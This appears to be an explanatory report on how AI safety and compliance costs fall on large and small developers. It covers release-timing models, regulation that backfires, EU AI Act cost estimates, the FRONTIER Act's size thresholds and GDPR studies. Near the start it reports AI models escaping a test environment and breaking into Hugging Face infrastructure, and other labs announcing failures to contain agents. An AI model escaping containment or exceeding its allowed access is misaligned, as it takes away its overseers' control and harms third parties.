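Developers can also save money by learning from each other's failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs an arrangement through which its members voluntarily share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of the arrangement are public. All six have very large budgets, though they are not equally close to the frontier. The arrangement may therefore help a large lagging developer while leaving out a small one.

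In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and to the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Because the disclosure was public, any developer that runs similar tests could learn from it where to look for weaknesses.

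A published report can't repair another organisation's test environment, so each organisation still has to find and fix the flaws in its own. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, as LawAI (2026) noted in its account of an event on the subject. All four were well funded, and each had a problem in its own systems. The announcements came too close together to show whether a warning from one organisation protects others.

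### Waiting for a rival to go first

A company can also learn about its own product by watching what happens to a competitor's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how this affects when companies release their products. The model has two identical companies and two periods. Each company's technology may turn out to be unsafe, and the two risks are positively correlated because AI developers use similar methods.

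When a company releases its product in the first period, both it and its rival learn whether the product is safe. If the product causes harm, the company pays for part of the damage and withdraws it. A company that waits can test its own product privately. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. If one company releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

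To illustrate the incentives, the table applies the formulas of Choi and colleagues to invented inputs and gives one company's expected profit over the two periods. A safe product earns $100 million per period if one company has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million. The chance that the technology is unsafe is 60%, and the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. In the first case, the private test catches 70% of unsafe products and the first company to release keeps 60% of the market. In the second, both figures are 90%.

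| First-period decisions | Weaker test, small first-mover advantage | Better test, large first-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only this company releases | $4 million | $16 million |
| Only the rival releases | $16 million | $4 million |
| Both wait and test | $4.7 million | $14.3 million |

With the weaker test, this company should wait whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, waiting earns $16 million instead of $10 million, because the company learns for free from the rival's experience whether the technology is safe. If the rival waits too, releasing first earns $4 million, less than the $4.7 million from testing. The rival reasons the same way, so neither releases, although both would earn more if they released together.

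In the second case, each company instead does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, because a company that comes second gets only a tenth of the market. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release early and earn $10 million each, even though their joint profit would be highest if both tested first, at $14.3 million each.

Choi and colleagues find that a race to release early becomes more likely as the first-mover advantage grows and as the technologies become more alike. For some parameter values, there are two possible outcomes, and a company releases early only because it expects its rival to. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies eventually stop racing and each waits for the other to release first. At still higher risk, both stay out of the first period even if they coordinate.

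Waiting in the first case costs the companies money, but it may be good for everyone else. If an accident would do enormous harm and the two periods matter about equally, the public is best off when neither company releases early.

The third row applies to a lagging developer that can't release in the first period anyway. Being second is worth $16 million or $4 million, depending mostly on how many customers stay with the leader. So a delay lets the developer learn from the leader's mistakes, but it can also leave it with hardly any market.

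However, the model is of little use for predicting who spends more on safety, because its two companies are identical and neither chooses how much to invest in making its product safer. A leader's clean record is also weaker evidence for a follower whose AI model works differently. If the follower's own tests are good enough and its technology is different enough, it will go ahead even after seeing the leader's product fail.

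### Building on another company's model

The most direct way for a developer to inherit safety work is to start from a model that already has it. A company that downloads an open-weight model, or rents access to a closed one, gets a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and avoids most of the cost of that training. But further training can weaken the refusals, so a company that adapts a model has to test it again. A medical or legal product also needs checks that the original developer never ran.

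*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines how regulation affects this inheritance. In its theoretical model, a general developer builds the original AI model and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both of them, and they agree how to split the revenue. The general developer then brings the AI model to some level of safety, and the specialist can add more. If either walks away, neither earns anything.

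In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. With revenue split equally, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875 (0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs).

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The rule still changes what happens if the general developer does no safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the general developer's revenue would halve. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 or leave the market.

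So the general developer contributes nothing. Its revenue drops slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245, but it no longer has any costs, so its profit rises by about 31%. The specialist's costs almost quadruple, to 0.2401, and its profit falls to 0.0049, which is just enough to keep it in the market. The product is slightly less safe than it was before the rule.

The revenue split affects who does the safety work. If the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the general developer takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work. The specialist makes no profit, and safety still ends up at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some rule set below the existing level of safety will backfire. The range of rules that backfire is narrower when the specialist gets a larger share.

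A stricter rule on both companies works much better. If the general developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each had been doing too little because it paid the full cost of its own work but received only half of the extra revenue. They could have promised each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and, without a binding rule, would have had a reason to break its promise.

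The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. Their willingness to pay is why the general developer does any safety work without a rule, and why the companies can gain from being required to do more. If customers paid only for performance, neither company would normally invest in safety unless it had to, and a weak rule could not make things worse. Ford's experience suggests that customers can be unwilling to pay for safety. Arbel writes that in 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. AI customers may be different, particularly businesses that would be liable for a model's mistakes, but the assumption that they will pay more for safety needs evidence.

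In the model, the specialist suffers because it moves second and the rule applies only to it. The model doesn't include fixed costs or company size, so a large bank that adapts an AI model could be in the same position as a startup. Still, many small AI companies are specialists of this kind, and some laws place duties on companies that modify AI models. These small companies save money when their supplier has already done safety work, but they lose that saving if the supplier stops doing it. A developer that downloads finished weights has some protection because the supplier can't remove safety work from a file it has already released, but the next version may come with less.

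### Paying for research together

Developers could also share the cost openly instead of waiting for spillovers. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $30 million. It is worth $150 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. If each contributes $20 million, each saves a net $10 million.

Felstead describes several ways for developers to share safety work, including joint testing, exchanging alignment methods and pooling computing power. Pooling computing power would particularly help smaller developers, which may otherwise be unable to afford intensive tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. The members of the Frontier Model Forum also support outside research through a shared AI Safety Fund.

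Pooling lowers the fixed cost, but equal contributions still take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. A $20 million contribution is 4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. If one developer of the larger size and four of the smaller size instead split the same $100 million total in proportion to revenue, each would contribute about 0.19%. The large developer would then pay $96 million for something that saves it $30 million, so it would refuse. Larger developers would agree to proportional contributions only if they gained more from the research, which they may well do, since they could lose more in an accident.

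Compulsory insurance could get around the refusal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a law requiring developers to insure through a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, would in effect force them into a joint research venture. The members would share the cost of the research and the savings from fewer accidents. Small developers would benefit only if the premiums reflected their size or risk.

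The legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead lists limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and the exchange of commercially sensitive information as possible concerns. Companies that share a test can still decide for themselves what to sell and when. An agreement to pause development is much closer to a limit on output, and a shared schedule of upcoming models could help companies avoid competing.

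In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation, and suggests legal protection modelled on existing rules for joint research. That seems reasonable for sharing tests and accident reports. But if only the leading developers could join, they could split the cost of safety work while each outsider bore it in full. If a law later required the same work of everyone, the members would have raised their rivals' costs. Making protection conditional on open membership or on publishing the results would reduce that danger.

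### What each developer still has to pay

The different routes save developers roughly the same kind of work. If someone discovers a method, writes a test or learns about a threat and shares it, others don't have to repeat that work, but every developer still has to apply the result to its own models, computers and customers.

| Component | Paid once for the industry, if shared | Paid again by every developer |
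|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and safety training | Finding methods that work, writing example data | Training its own models and checking the result |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing software and public tasks | Computing, private tests, reading results and fixing faults |
| Misuse filters | The design | Fitting the filter to each model, attacking it and running it |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Methods of detection | Screening its own agents and reviewing alerts |
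| Security | Knowledge of attacks and defences | Guarding its own weights, staff and computers |
| Documentation | Templates and standards | Describing its own models and tests |

Lagging developers therefore pay less for the same level of safety, but they save mainly on discovery, and the saving may not be enough to offset the disadvantage of being small. In the previous section's example, safety took 14.6% of the small laggard's revenue and 1.6% of the large leader's. If the laggard could copy $25 million of its $60 million standing programme, safety would take 9.6% of its revenue. It could not get the entire programme for free, because the programme includes the laggard's own security, but even if it could, its releases and filters would still cost 2.6% of revenue.

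A large lagging developer gets the same savings but hardly needs them. Fixed safety costs fall hardest on the small specialist that leads its niche, such as the protein-design developer in the first section. It has little revenue, and there may be no developer ahead of it whose work it can copy when it deals with the dangers particular to its field.

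## AI laws: estimated compliance costs and size thresholds

Copying can lower a developer's safety costs, but laws can raise them and determine which developers have to pay. People arguing about the cost of AI laws often cite two figures: 17% of the price of an AI system, and €400,000 for a small company. Both trace back to a single European study from 2021, when EU lawmakers had not yet written any rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. So neither figure covers frontier developers or the code of practice that the EU published for them in 2025.

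### The 17%

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated for the European Commission what the draft AI Act would cost companies. The draft's main duties applied to *high-risk* systems, a legal category for particular uses of AI, such as software that decides who gets into a school. DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, reported the estimate as about €30,000 a year for an average product, or 17% of its cost. Those figures imply that the product cost around €175,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier model.

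The 17% figure doesn't show whether compliance costs are fixed or grow with the system. If the €30,000 pays for records and checks that any product needs, compliance would add 1.7% to the cost of a €1.75 million system. If the work grows in proportion to the system's cost, it would still add 17%. The UK government, in *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, criticised the European study for calculating only total compliance costs across the EU. The study therefore leaves open whether small firms bear a disproportionate share, although its figure is the one people quote most often on that question.

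*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, sets out two limits on the 17% figure. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of all AI systems. The full 17% applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already, so one that already checks its systems for accuracy pays less. This is again the difference between safety cost and compliance cost, and it favours companies of any size that had better practices before the law.

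The clarification responded to a policy paper by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank. The paper's main estimate appeared in the title of its press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. CEPS concluded that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe. If the act covers 10% of that investment, his estimate falls to about €3 billion, and existing good practice would reduce it further. Mueller also counted more than a third of the non-financial economy as high-risk, whereas the act applies that label only to specific uses within a sector.

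### The €400,000

The second figure is the cost of a *quality management system*, a company's written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a product. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Mueller wrote that a small business would face costs of "up to €400,000", and CEPS suspects that he added the upper estimate to one year's upkeep. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, then described the system as a one-off cost of "at least €400,000", which turned Mueller's maximum into a minimum.

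Mueller and Voss both used the example of a firm with €10 million in turnover, and Voss gave it a profit margin of 10%. At the upper estimate, the firm would lose 40% of its profit in the first year and 7% in each later year, an average of about 14% a year over five years. A firm a hundred times larger with one such product would lose 0.4% of its profit in the first year. The corrected figures still put a small company that starts from nothing at a serious disadvantage, though much of that disadvantage is temporary.

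The number of companies that would have to build a quality system from scratch is disputed. The Commission told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 figure came from the medical-device sector and represented a "truly exceptional case", since most of the companies concerned already had such systems under product-safety law. Mueller stood by his calculation and cited the study's own numbers. The final act softened the requirement by making the quality system proportionate to the size of the company and allowing the very smallest firms to use a simplified one.

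Official estimates were even lower. A table in the European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists one-off costs of €6,000 to €7,000 per application, recurrent costs of €5,000 to €8,000, and verification costs of €3,000 to €7,500. The maximums add up to €22,500, compared with €30,000 a year in the study. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) attribute the difference to the Commission relying on the study but leaving out some categories of cost. The board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's assessments, gave the draft a negative opinion.

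A more recent industry estimate is over four times CEPS's figure for upkeep. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts the yearly cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. According to *Making digital regulation work*, the association worked with the General Catalyst Institute and interviewed 23 European AI providers, including the model developer Mistral. The interviews dealt with technical standards that the companies were still expecting, so the €300,000 is closer to a forecast by companies that would have to pay it than to a record of actual spending.

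### A start-up's margin

*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published in the Harvard student journal Kennedy School Review, simulates the accounts of a start-up and a technology giant. Each pays 5% of revenue in variable compliance costs plus a fixed amount. When the fixed amount rises by 200%, the start-up's operating margin drops from 13% to −7%, while the giant's barely changes.

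The result follows from the inputs. A 200% rise in the fixed compliance cost lowers the start-up's margin by 20 points, so that cost must have been 10% of revenue originally. The start-up's margin before compliance was 28%. Other compliance costs take 5 points, so the margin falls from 13% to −7% when the fixed cost rises from 10% to 30% of revenue. With the same fixed costs, a company with a hundred times the revenue and the same 28% margin would fall from 22.9% to 22.7%. The simulation is a sound illustration of how fixed costs work, but it contains no evidence that any law costs a start-up 10% of its revenue, let alone 30%.

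The article's evidence comes from PerceptIn, its authors' own self-driving vehicle company. In China, which lacked testing standards, PerceptIn spent an unbudgeted $300,000 a year on simulated road scenarios. A European city asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios, which took 400 person-days instead of 20 and cost $200,000 instead of $10,000. In Japan the company spent $500,000 over two years, partly on marketing to win the government's confidence. On average, compliance cost $344,000 per deployment, 2.3 times what the company spent on research and development.

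That ratio isn't comparable to the 17% for the EU's AI Act, although the article sets them side by side, because PerceptIn was seeking permission to put vehicles on streets, which would need some safety approval even without any AI. The case does show how expensive vague rules can be. The European bill was twenty times the budget because nobody knew in advance what the city would accept, and a large company can absorb an unexpected $190,000 far more easily than a small one.

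### Who the frontier laws cover

American lawmakers have mostly tried to deal with the problem by exempting small developers. Their laws start with a minimum amount of computing power used in training, usually 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations). They then add a *size threshold*, a level of revenue or spending above which the heavier duties apply.

| Law or proposal | Models or uses covered | Size test | Status in early December 2026 |
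|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Heavier duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | None | Duties began in August 2025 |
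| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Specific uses | No exemption, but simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for small firms | The 2026 Omnibus moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over 36 months | In committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal | The most capable models | As examples, $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending | Proposal only |

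Illinois has a related law, SB 315, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* groups with the California and New York statutes. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that a Utah bill with the same $500 million threshold died in the state senate after the White House called the bill "unfixable". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the threshold also appeared in a June draft of a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's duties largely mirrored those in the state laws.

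The EU has no equivalent exemption. A small developer that trains a model above 10²⁵ operations faces the same presumption of "systemic risk" as Google. Small firms do get concessions under the rules for high-risk systems. The Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law, gave companies more time. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus also extended the concessions to companies with up to 749 employees.

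Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has been rewriting it since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

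The dispute over the bill is largely about *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The July version would stop states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*). Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argued that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

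Each additional set of rules does add a fixed cost. But the frontier laws are a weak example, because they resemble one another and spare developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue the heaviest duties. CCIA's headline estimate is that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes, so the estimate doesn't measure compliance costs.

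### The FRONTIER tiers in numbers

The U.S. House of Representatives bill *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three levels of duty. Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new or substantially changed model at release and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit, register with the government for a fee, and submit summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, normally every three months. A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which assesses it continuously and reports at least twice a year.

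Hardly any of the bill's compliance cost rises with sales, so it would take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. Only the bill's size thresholds can protect small developers from this.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Spread evenly, $50 million over three years is under $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's revenue threshold. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $400 million in annual AI spending would be exempt from California's heavier duties but subject to the FRONTIER Act's, so a single national rule would not necessarily be cheaper for it.

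Suppose that a large developer's duties cost $10 million a year (an invented figure). One company has just entered the large-developer tier, with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Another is at the top of the tier, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Both owe the same duties, because the next tier requires revenue above $5 billion.

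| | Just above the lower line | At the top of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly revenue | $20 million | $1.67 billion |
| Average yearly AI spending | $333 million | $3.33 billion |
| $10 million duty as share of revenue | 50% | 0.6% |
| $10 million duty as share of AI spending | 3% | 0.3% |

A duty costing $10 million a year would take half of this company's revenue but add only 3% to its AI spending, which is over sixteen times its revenue and funded almost entirely by investors. The spending test covers only developers that spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI, so the duty can never cost them more than 3% of their AI budgets. A revenue test with a threshold of $500 million a year limits the same cost to 2% of revenue.

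The top tier can be harder on developers that have just reached it. Anthropic's share of its planned investment in embedded evaluation is at least $200 million a year. If independent verification cost as much, it would equal 12% of yearly revenue for a developer just over the $5 billion line and 0.6% for Anthropic. Verification should cost much less, since Anthropic's figure includes building up a new profession, but whatever the cost, the smaller developer would spend twenty times as large a share of its revenue on it as Anthropic would.

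Fines in the bill don't depend on a developer's size either. The maximum for breaking the transparency, audit or verification duties is $1 million a day for each violation, so after ten days a developer that skips the $10 million duty could owe more than it saved. Twenty days of fines at that rate would equal a year's revenue for the company with $20 million in revenue, while a full year of them would equal 0.7% of revenue for one with $50 billion. The EU caps most fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, using the higher of the two for most firms and the lower for small ones.

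Revenue and spending don't measure capability. The four invented developers from the first section illustrate the consequences, assuming each one's figures stayed the same for three years and each trained a general-purpose model above 10²⁶ operations.

| Developer | 36-month revenue | 36-month AI spending | FRONTIER tier | Above California's $500 million line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and leading | $150 billion | $90 billion | Very large | Yes |
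| Large and lagging | $150 billion | $15 billion | Very large | Yes |
| Small and lagging | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Large | No |
| Small but leading in a niche | $300 million | $6 billion | Large | No |

The big firm with the weak AI division gets the strictest treatment, because revenue from its other businesses counts toward its size. The niche leader gets lighter duties, even though its speciality is more dangerous. It might even be exempt, because the bill covers only models designed for general use, and a protein-design model may not qualify. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and the bill distinguishes between developers mainly by size.

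### Revenue, computing power or the whole company

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants AI laws to base their size thresholds on revenue. It invests in AI start-ups and would gain from exempting them, but its technical argument against thresholds based on a model's cost deserves attention. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) point out that several companies may contribute to one model. If developer A spends $10 million adapting a model that cost developer B $40 million, it is unclear whether A's model cost $10 million or $50 million. They also cite a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's models on the output of DeepSeek's own model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000 and all the research behind it cost closer to $1 billion.

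A related complaint about thresholds based on computing power is that computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. In 2023 the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for any model with over a billion parameters. By 2025 that rule would have covered most commercial models. Revenue is easier to measure, and a company that has it can afford lawyers and auditors.

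The size threshold a16z proposes is too high. Appenzeller and Perault suggest borrowing a $550 billion cutoff from a competition bill, and also mention a Texas proposal with a $100 billion revenue threshold. A $100 billion threshold would have exempted Anthropic as well as start-ups. Even a low revenue threshold would exempt a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells nothing.

Developers know how much computing power they will use before they train a model, so a threshold based on it can impose duties before the model poses a danger. Computing power also roughly tracks capability, unlike revenue. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. As chips get cheaper, smaller and less advanced developers cross it, which is a16z's concern. Better training methods also make models below the threshold as capable as those that used to be above it, which a16z doesn't mention.

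One argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based approach is that many of a regulator's concerns, such as security against theft or the use of AI inside the laboratory, apply to the company rather than to any one model. A test based on a company's total AI spending also solves the puzzle about developers A and B, because A counts its $10 million, B counts its $40 million, and nobody has to price the finished model. The total also includes failed experiments. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run. They see this as a reason against cost thresholds, because a start-up that spends heavily to compete would look like a very large company. That fairly describes the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, though the consequences are modest at 3% of the budget.

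The bill combines all three approaches, with some odd results. Its definition of AI spending includes security and evaluation, so safety work pushes a developer towards the spending threshold. A company with $980 million in other development costs that spends $30 million on testing becomes "large" because of the testing. The rule for computing power adds a model's original training to any later changes. On one reading, a small company that adapts a downloaded frontier model therefore counts as having trained a frontier model and must file the basic reports. It would not need the framework or the audit unless it also met the spending test.

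### What an exemption costs

A threshold saves small developers money but creates a jump in costs for those that grow past it. A developer can cross the FRONTIER threshold on the first day of any month. Once the law is fully in effect, a developer that crosses it has 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register. Suppose a company with enough AI spending to qualify expects $60 million in revenue over three years. It could stay at $50 million and avoid $30 million in compliance costs over that period. Even if the extra sales cost nothing to make, they would cover the compliance costs only if total revenue reached at least $80 million.

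Most AI developers probably have little incentive to keep sales below $50 million to avoid audits. A company that has spent a billion dollars building a model wants far more than that in sales and will not turn customers away to save on audits. The incentive should be stronger for companies whose sales would naturally fall near the threshold, so evidence from industries with many small firms may not apply to AI. The 36-month window weakens the incentive a little, since one good month rarely determines whether a company crosses the threshold. Duties that rose gradually with company size would further reduce the jump in compliance costs. The registration fee is an obvious place to start because it has to cover the cost of running the register, but the bill leaves open whether developers pay equal amounts.

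Size thresholds may also exempt dangerous models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with $5 billion in AI spending and no revenue is not "large", because it has to meet both the spending and revenue tests. If it uses its model only internally, it also has no release to report on. It would have to report a serious incident, but it would not need a safety framework or have to report regularly on its internal risks. A small model trained on a larger one's output can also gain much of the larger model's ability while staying far below 10²⁶ operations.

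The official in charge of the thresholds may raise them by regulation but has no power to lower them. Under the bill, the official is supposed to consider improvements in training efficiency, which would often be a reason to lower the thresholds, since these improvements let a developer reach the same capability with less money and computing power. Raising the thresholds protects lagging developers from rules written for an earlier frontier, but it does nothing about a small developer that reaches a dangerous capability with little money.

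According to Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's size. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a new finding. A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. However, the power would cover only models above 10²⁶ operations, and the government would have to notice the risk in a company that files few reports.

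### Automating the paperwork

Size thresholds exempt some developers from the fixed cost of compliance without reducing it, but software might reduce the cost itself. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes a system in which an "Inspector" compares information about an AI system with the law and identifies any violation. A "Mechanic" then tries to fix the violation, for example by removing faulty training data or correcting a document. The two steps repeat until the Inspector finds no violations.

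Marino and Lane expect this to lower compliance costs and so help competition, but they propose a research plan and don't measure any savings. They also repeat the 17% and €400,000 figures. Some of the obstacles they describe would be hardest on small companies. The Inspector needs complete, current information about the whole system, and collecting it is a large job for each developer, however cheap the software is. Information from outside suppliers also has to be verified, sometimes without direct access to the data, which they call an open problem. Start-ups that build on someone else's model depend most on such information.

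The law also limits how much compliance work a developer can hand over to software. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly audit by an independent third party with relevant expertise, and a lead auditor must sign the result. Suppose the $10 million compliance cost consists of $3 million for the audit, $3 million for tests, and $4 million for gathering evidence and writing reports. If software cut the last item by three-quarters, the total would fall to $7 million. The cost would fall from 50% to 35% of revenue for the developer with $20 million in revenue, and from 0.6% to 0.4% for the one with $1.67 billion.

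The smaller company saves far more relative to its revenue, but its burden is still over eighty times as heavy because an equal percentage cut leaves the ratio unchanged. The software's pricing could matter as much as its effectiveness. A flat licence fee would keep compliance a fixed cost, while a price based on the customer's revenue or use would make part of it variable. The Kennedy School Review article proposes something similar, with firms selling compliance as a service and spreading the cost of learning the rules across many start-ups. PerceptIn might have saved much of its 400 person-days if such a firm had already taken another company through the same city's approval process.

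## What studies of other regulated industries found

Estimates of what AI laws will cost are mostly forecasts, because the laws are new. Economists have had much longer to measure how older regulations affected companies of different sizes. The best studies compare companies subject to a rule with similar companies that were not, but even these studies have serious gaps.

### European data protection law

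The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies may use personal data. It took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Some of its requirements resemble those in AI laws, such as assessing risks, keeping records, securing systems and reporting breaches.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. Sites initially had about 14 suppliers on average. A week after the law took effect, that number had fallen by 15%, or about two per site.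 Sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

The websites chose their suppliers, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have preferred large ones for their better products or lower legal risk. The small suppliers' own compliance costs may therefore explain little of the result. A small AI developer could lose business customers in the same way even if it met every legal requirement cheaply.

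By the end of 2018 both the number of suppliers and their concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Websites may have overreacted at first, or they may have stopped worrying because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely, fit the second explanation a little better. They were 25.3% more concentrated in the first week and still 6.3% more concentrated at the end of the year. But websites had been adding suppliers for over a decade, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected sites to show how many suppliers websites would have added without the law. The drop in the first week is therefore much better evidence of the law's effect than the recovery is. The study also lacked data on suppliers' prices, so it could not show whether the biggest ones used their stronger position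 to charge more.

Profits measure the burden more directly. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used data on 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. Their main analysis excluded companies based in the EU. They scored each remaining company by the share of its industry's output in its country that was sold to European consumers, then compared high- and low-scoring companies before and after 2018.

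Frey and Presidente found no statistically significant effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on profits or sales across all the industries they studied. Among technology companies, greater exposure to the law was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits and no change in sales, which suggests that it raised costs without driving customers away. One-off expenses rose by about 23% and wage bills by about 11%. From 2019 they could no longer detect an effect on profits, so much of the cost was probably a single round of new computer systems and procedures.

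The 2.1% average is small, and the gap between small and large companies may be about the same size. When Frey and Presidente measured size by number of employees, small companies did about two percentage points worse than large ones. When they used total assets, only small companies had a statistically significant fall in profits. When they used sales, size made no difference. Their database contains too many large, productive companies to be good for this comparison. They also don't claim that the law caused the losses. The exposure score is crude, because two software companies in the same country get the same score even if only one has European customers.

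*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), an earlier working paper version of the same study, reported much larger falls in profits, of 8% across the whole sample and almost double that for small technology companies. Frey and Presidente's published estimates replace those figures, so an argument about AI laws should not rely on the 8%.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had the best comparison group of the three GDPR studies. It used a large cloud-computing provider's monthly records of how much data customers stored and how much computing they bought. It compared companies that used data centres only in Europe with American companies in the same industry that had used the cloud about as heavily before the law. The two groups had followed the same trend until 2018. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies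 stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing.

Demirer and colleagues estimate from these changes that the law raised the variable cost of storing and using data by 22% on average, and by 28% for software companies. But data made up only 23% of what companies spent on data and computing together, so the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Because data and computing are a small part of what most companies spend, total variable costs rose by just 0.6% for software companies, 0.2% for other services and 0.1% for manufacturers. Across all the European companies in these industries, that still comes to €18.1 billion a year.

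Data costs rose less at companies with more employees. Small companies therefore apparently paid more for each unit of data, and they also had fewer sales over which to spread their fixed costs. Even if a software company's data costs rose by twice the average, its total costs would rise by only about 1.2%.

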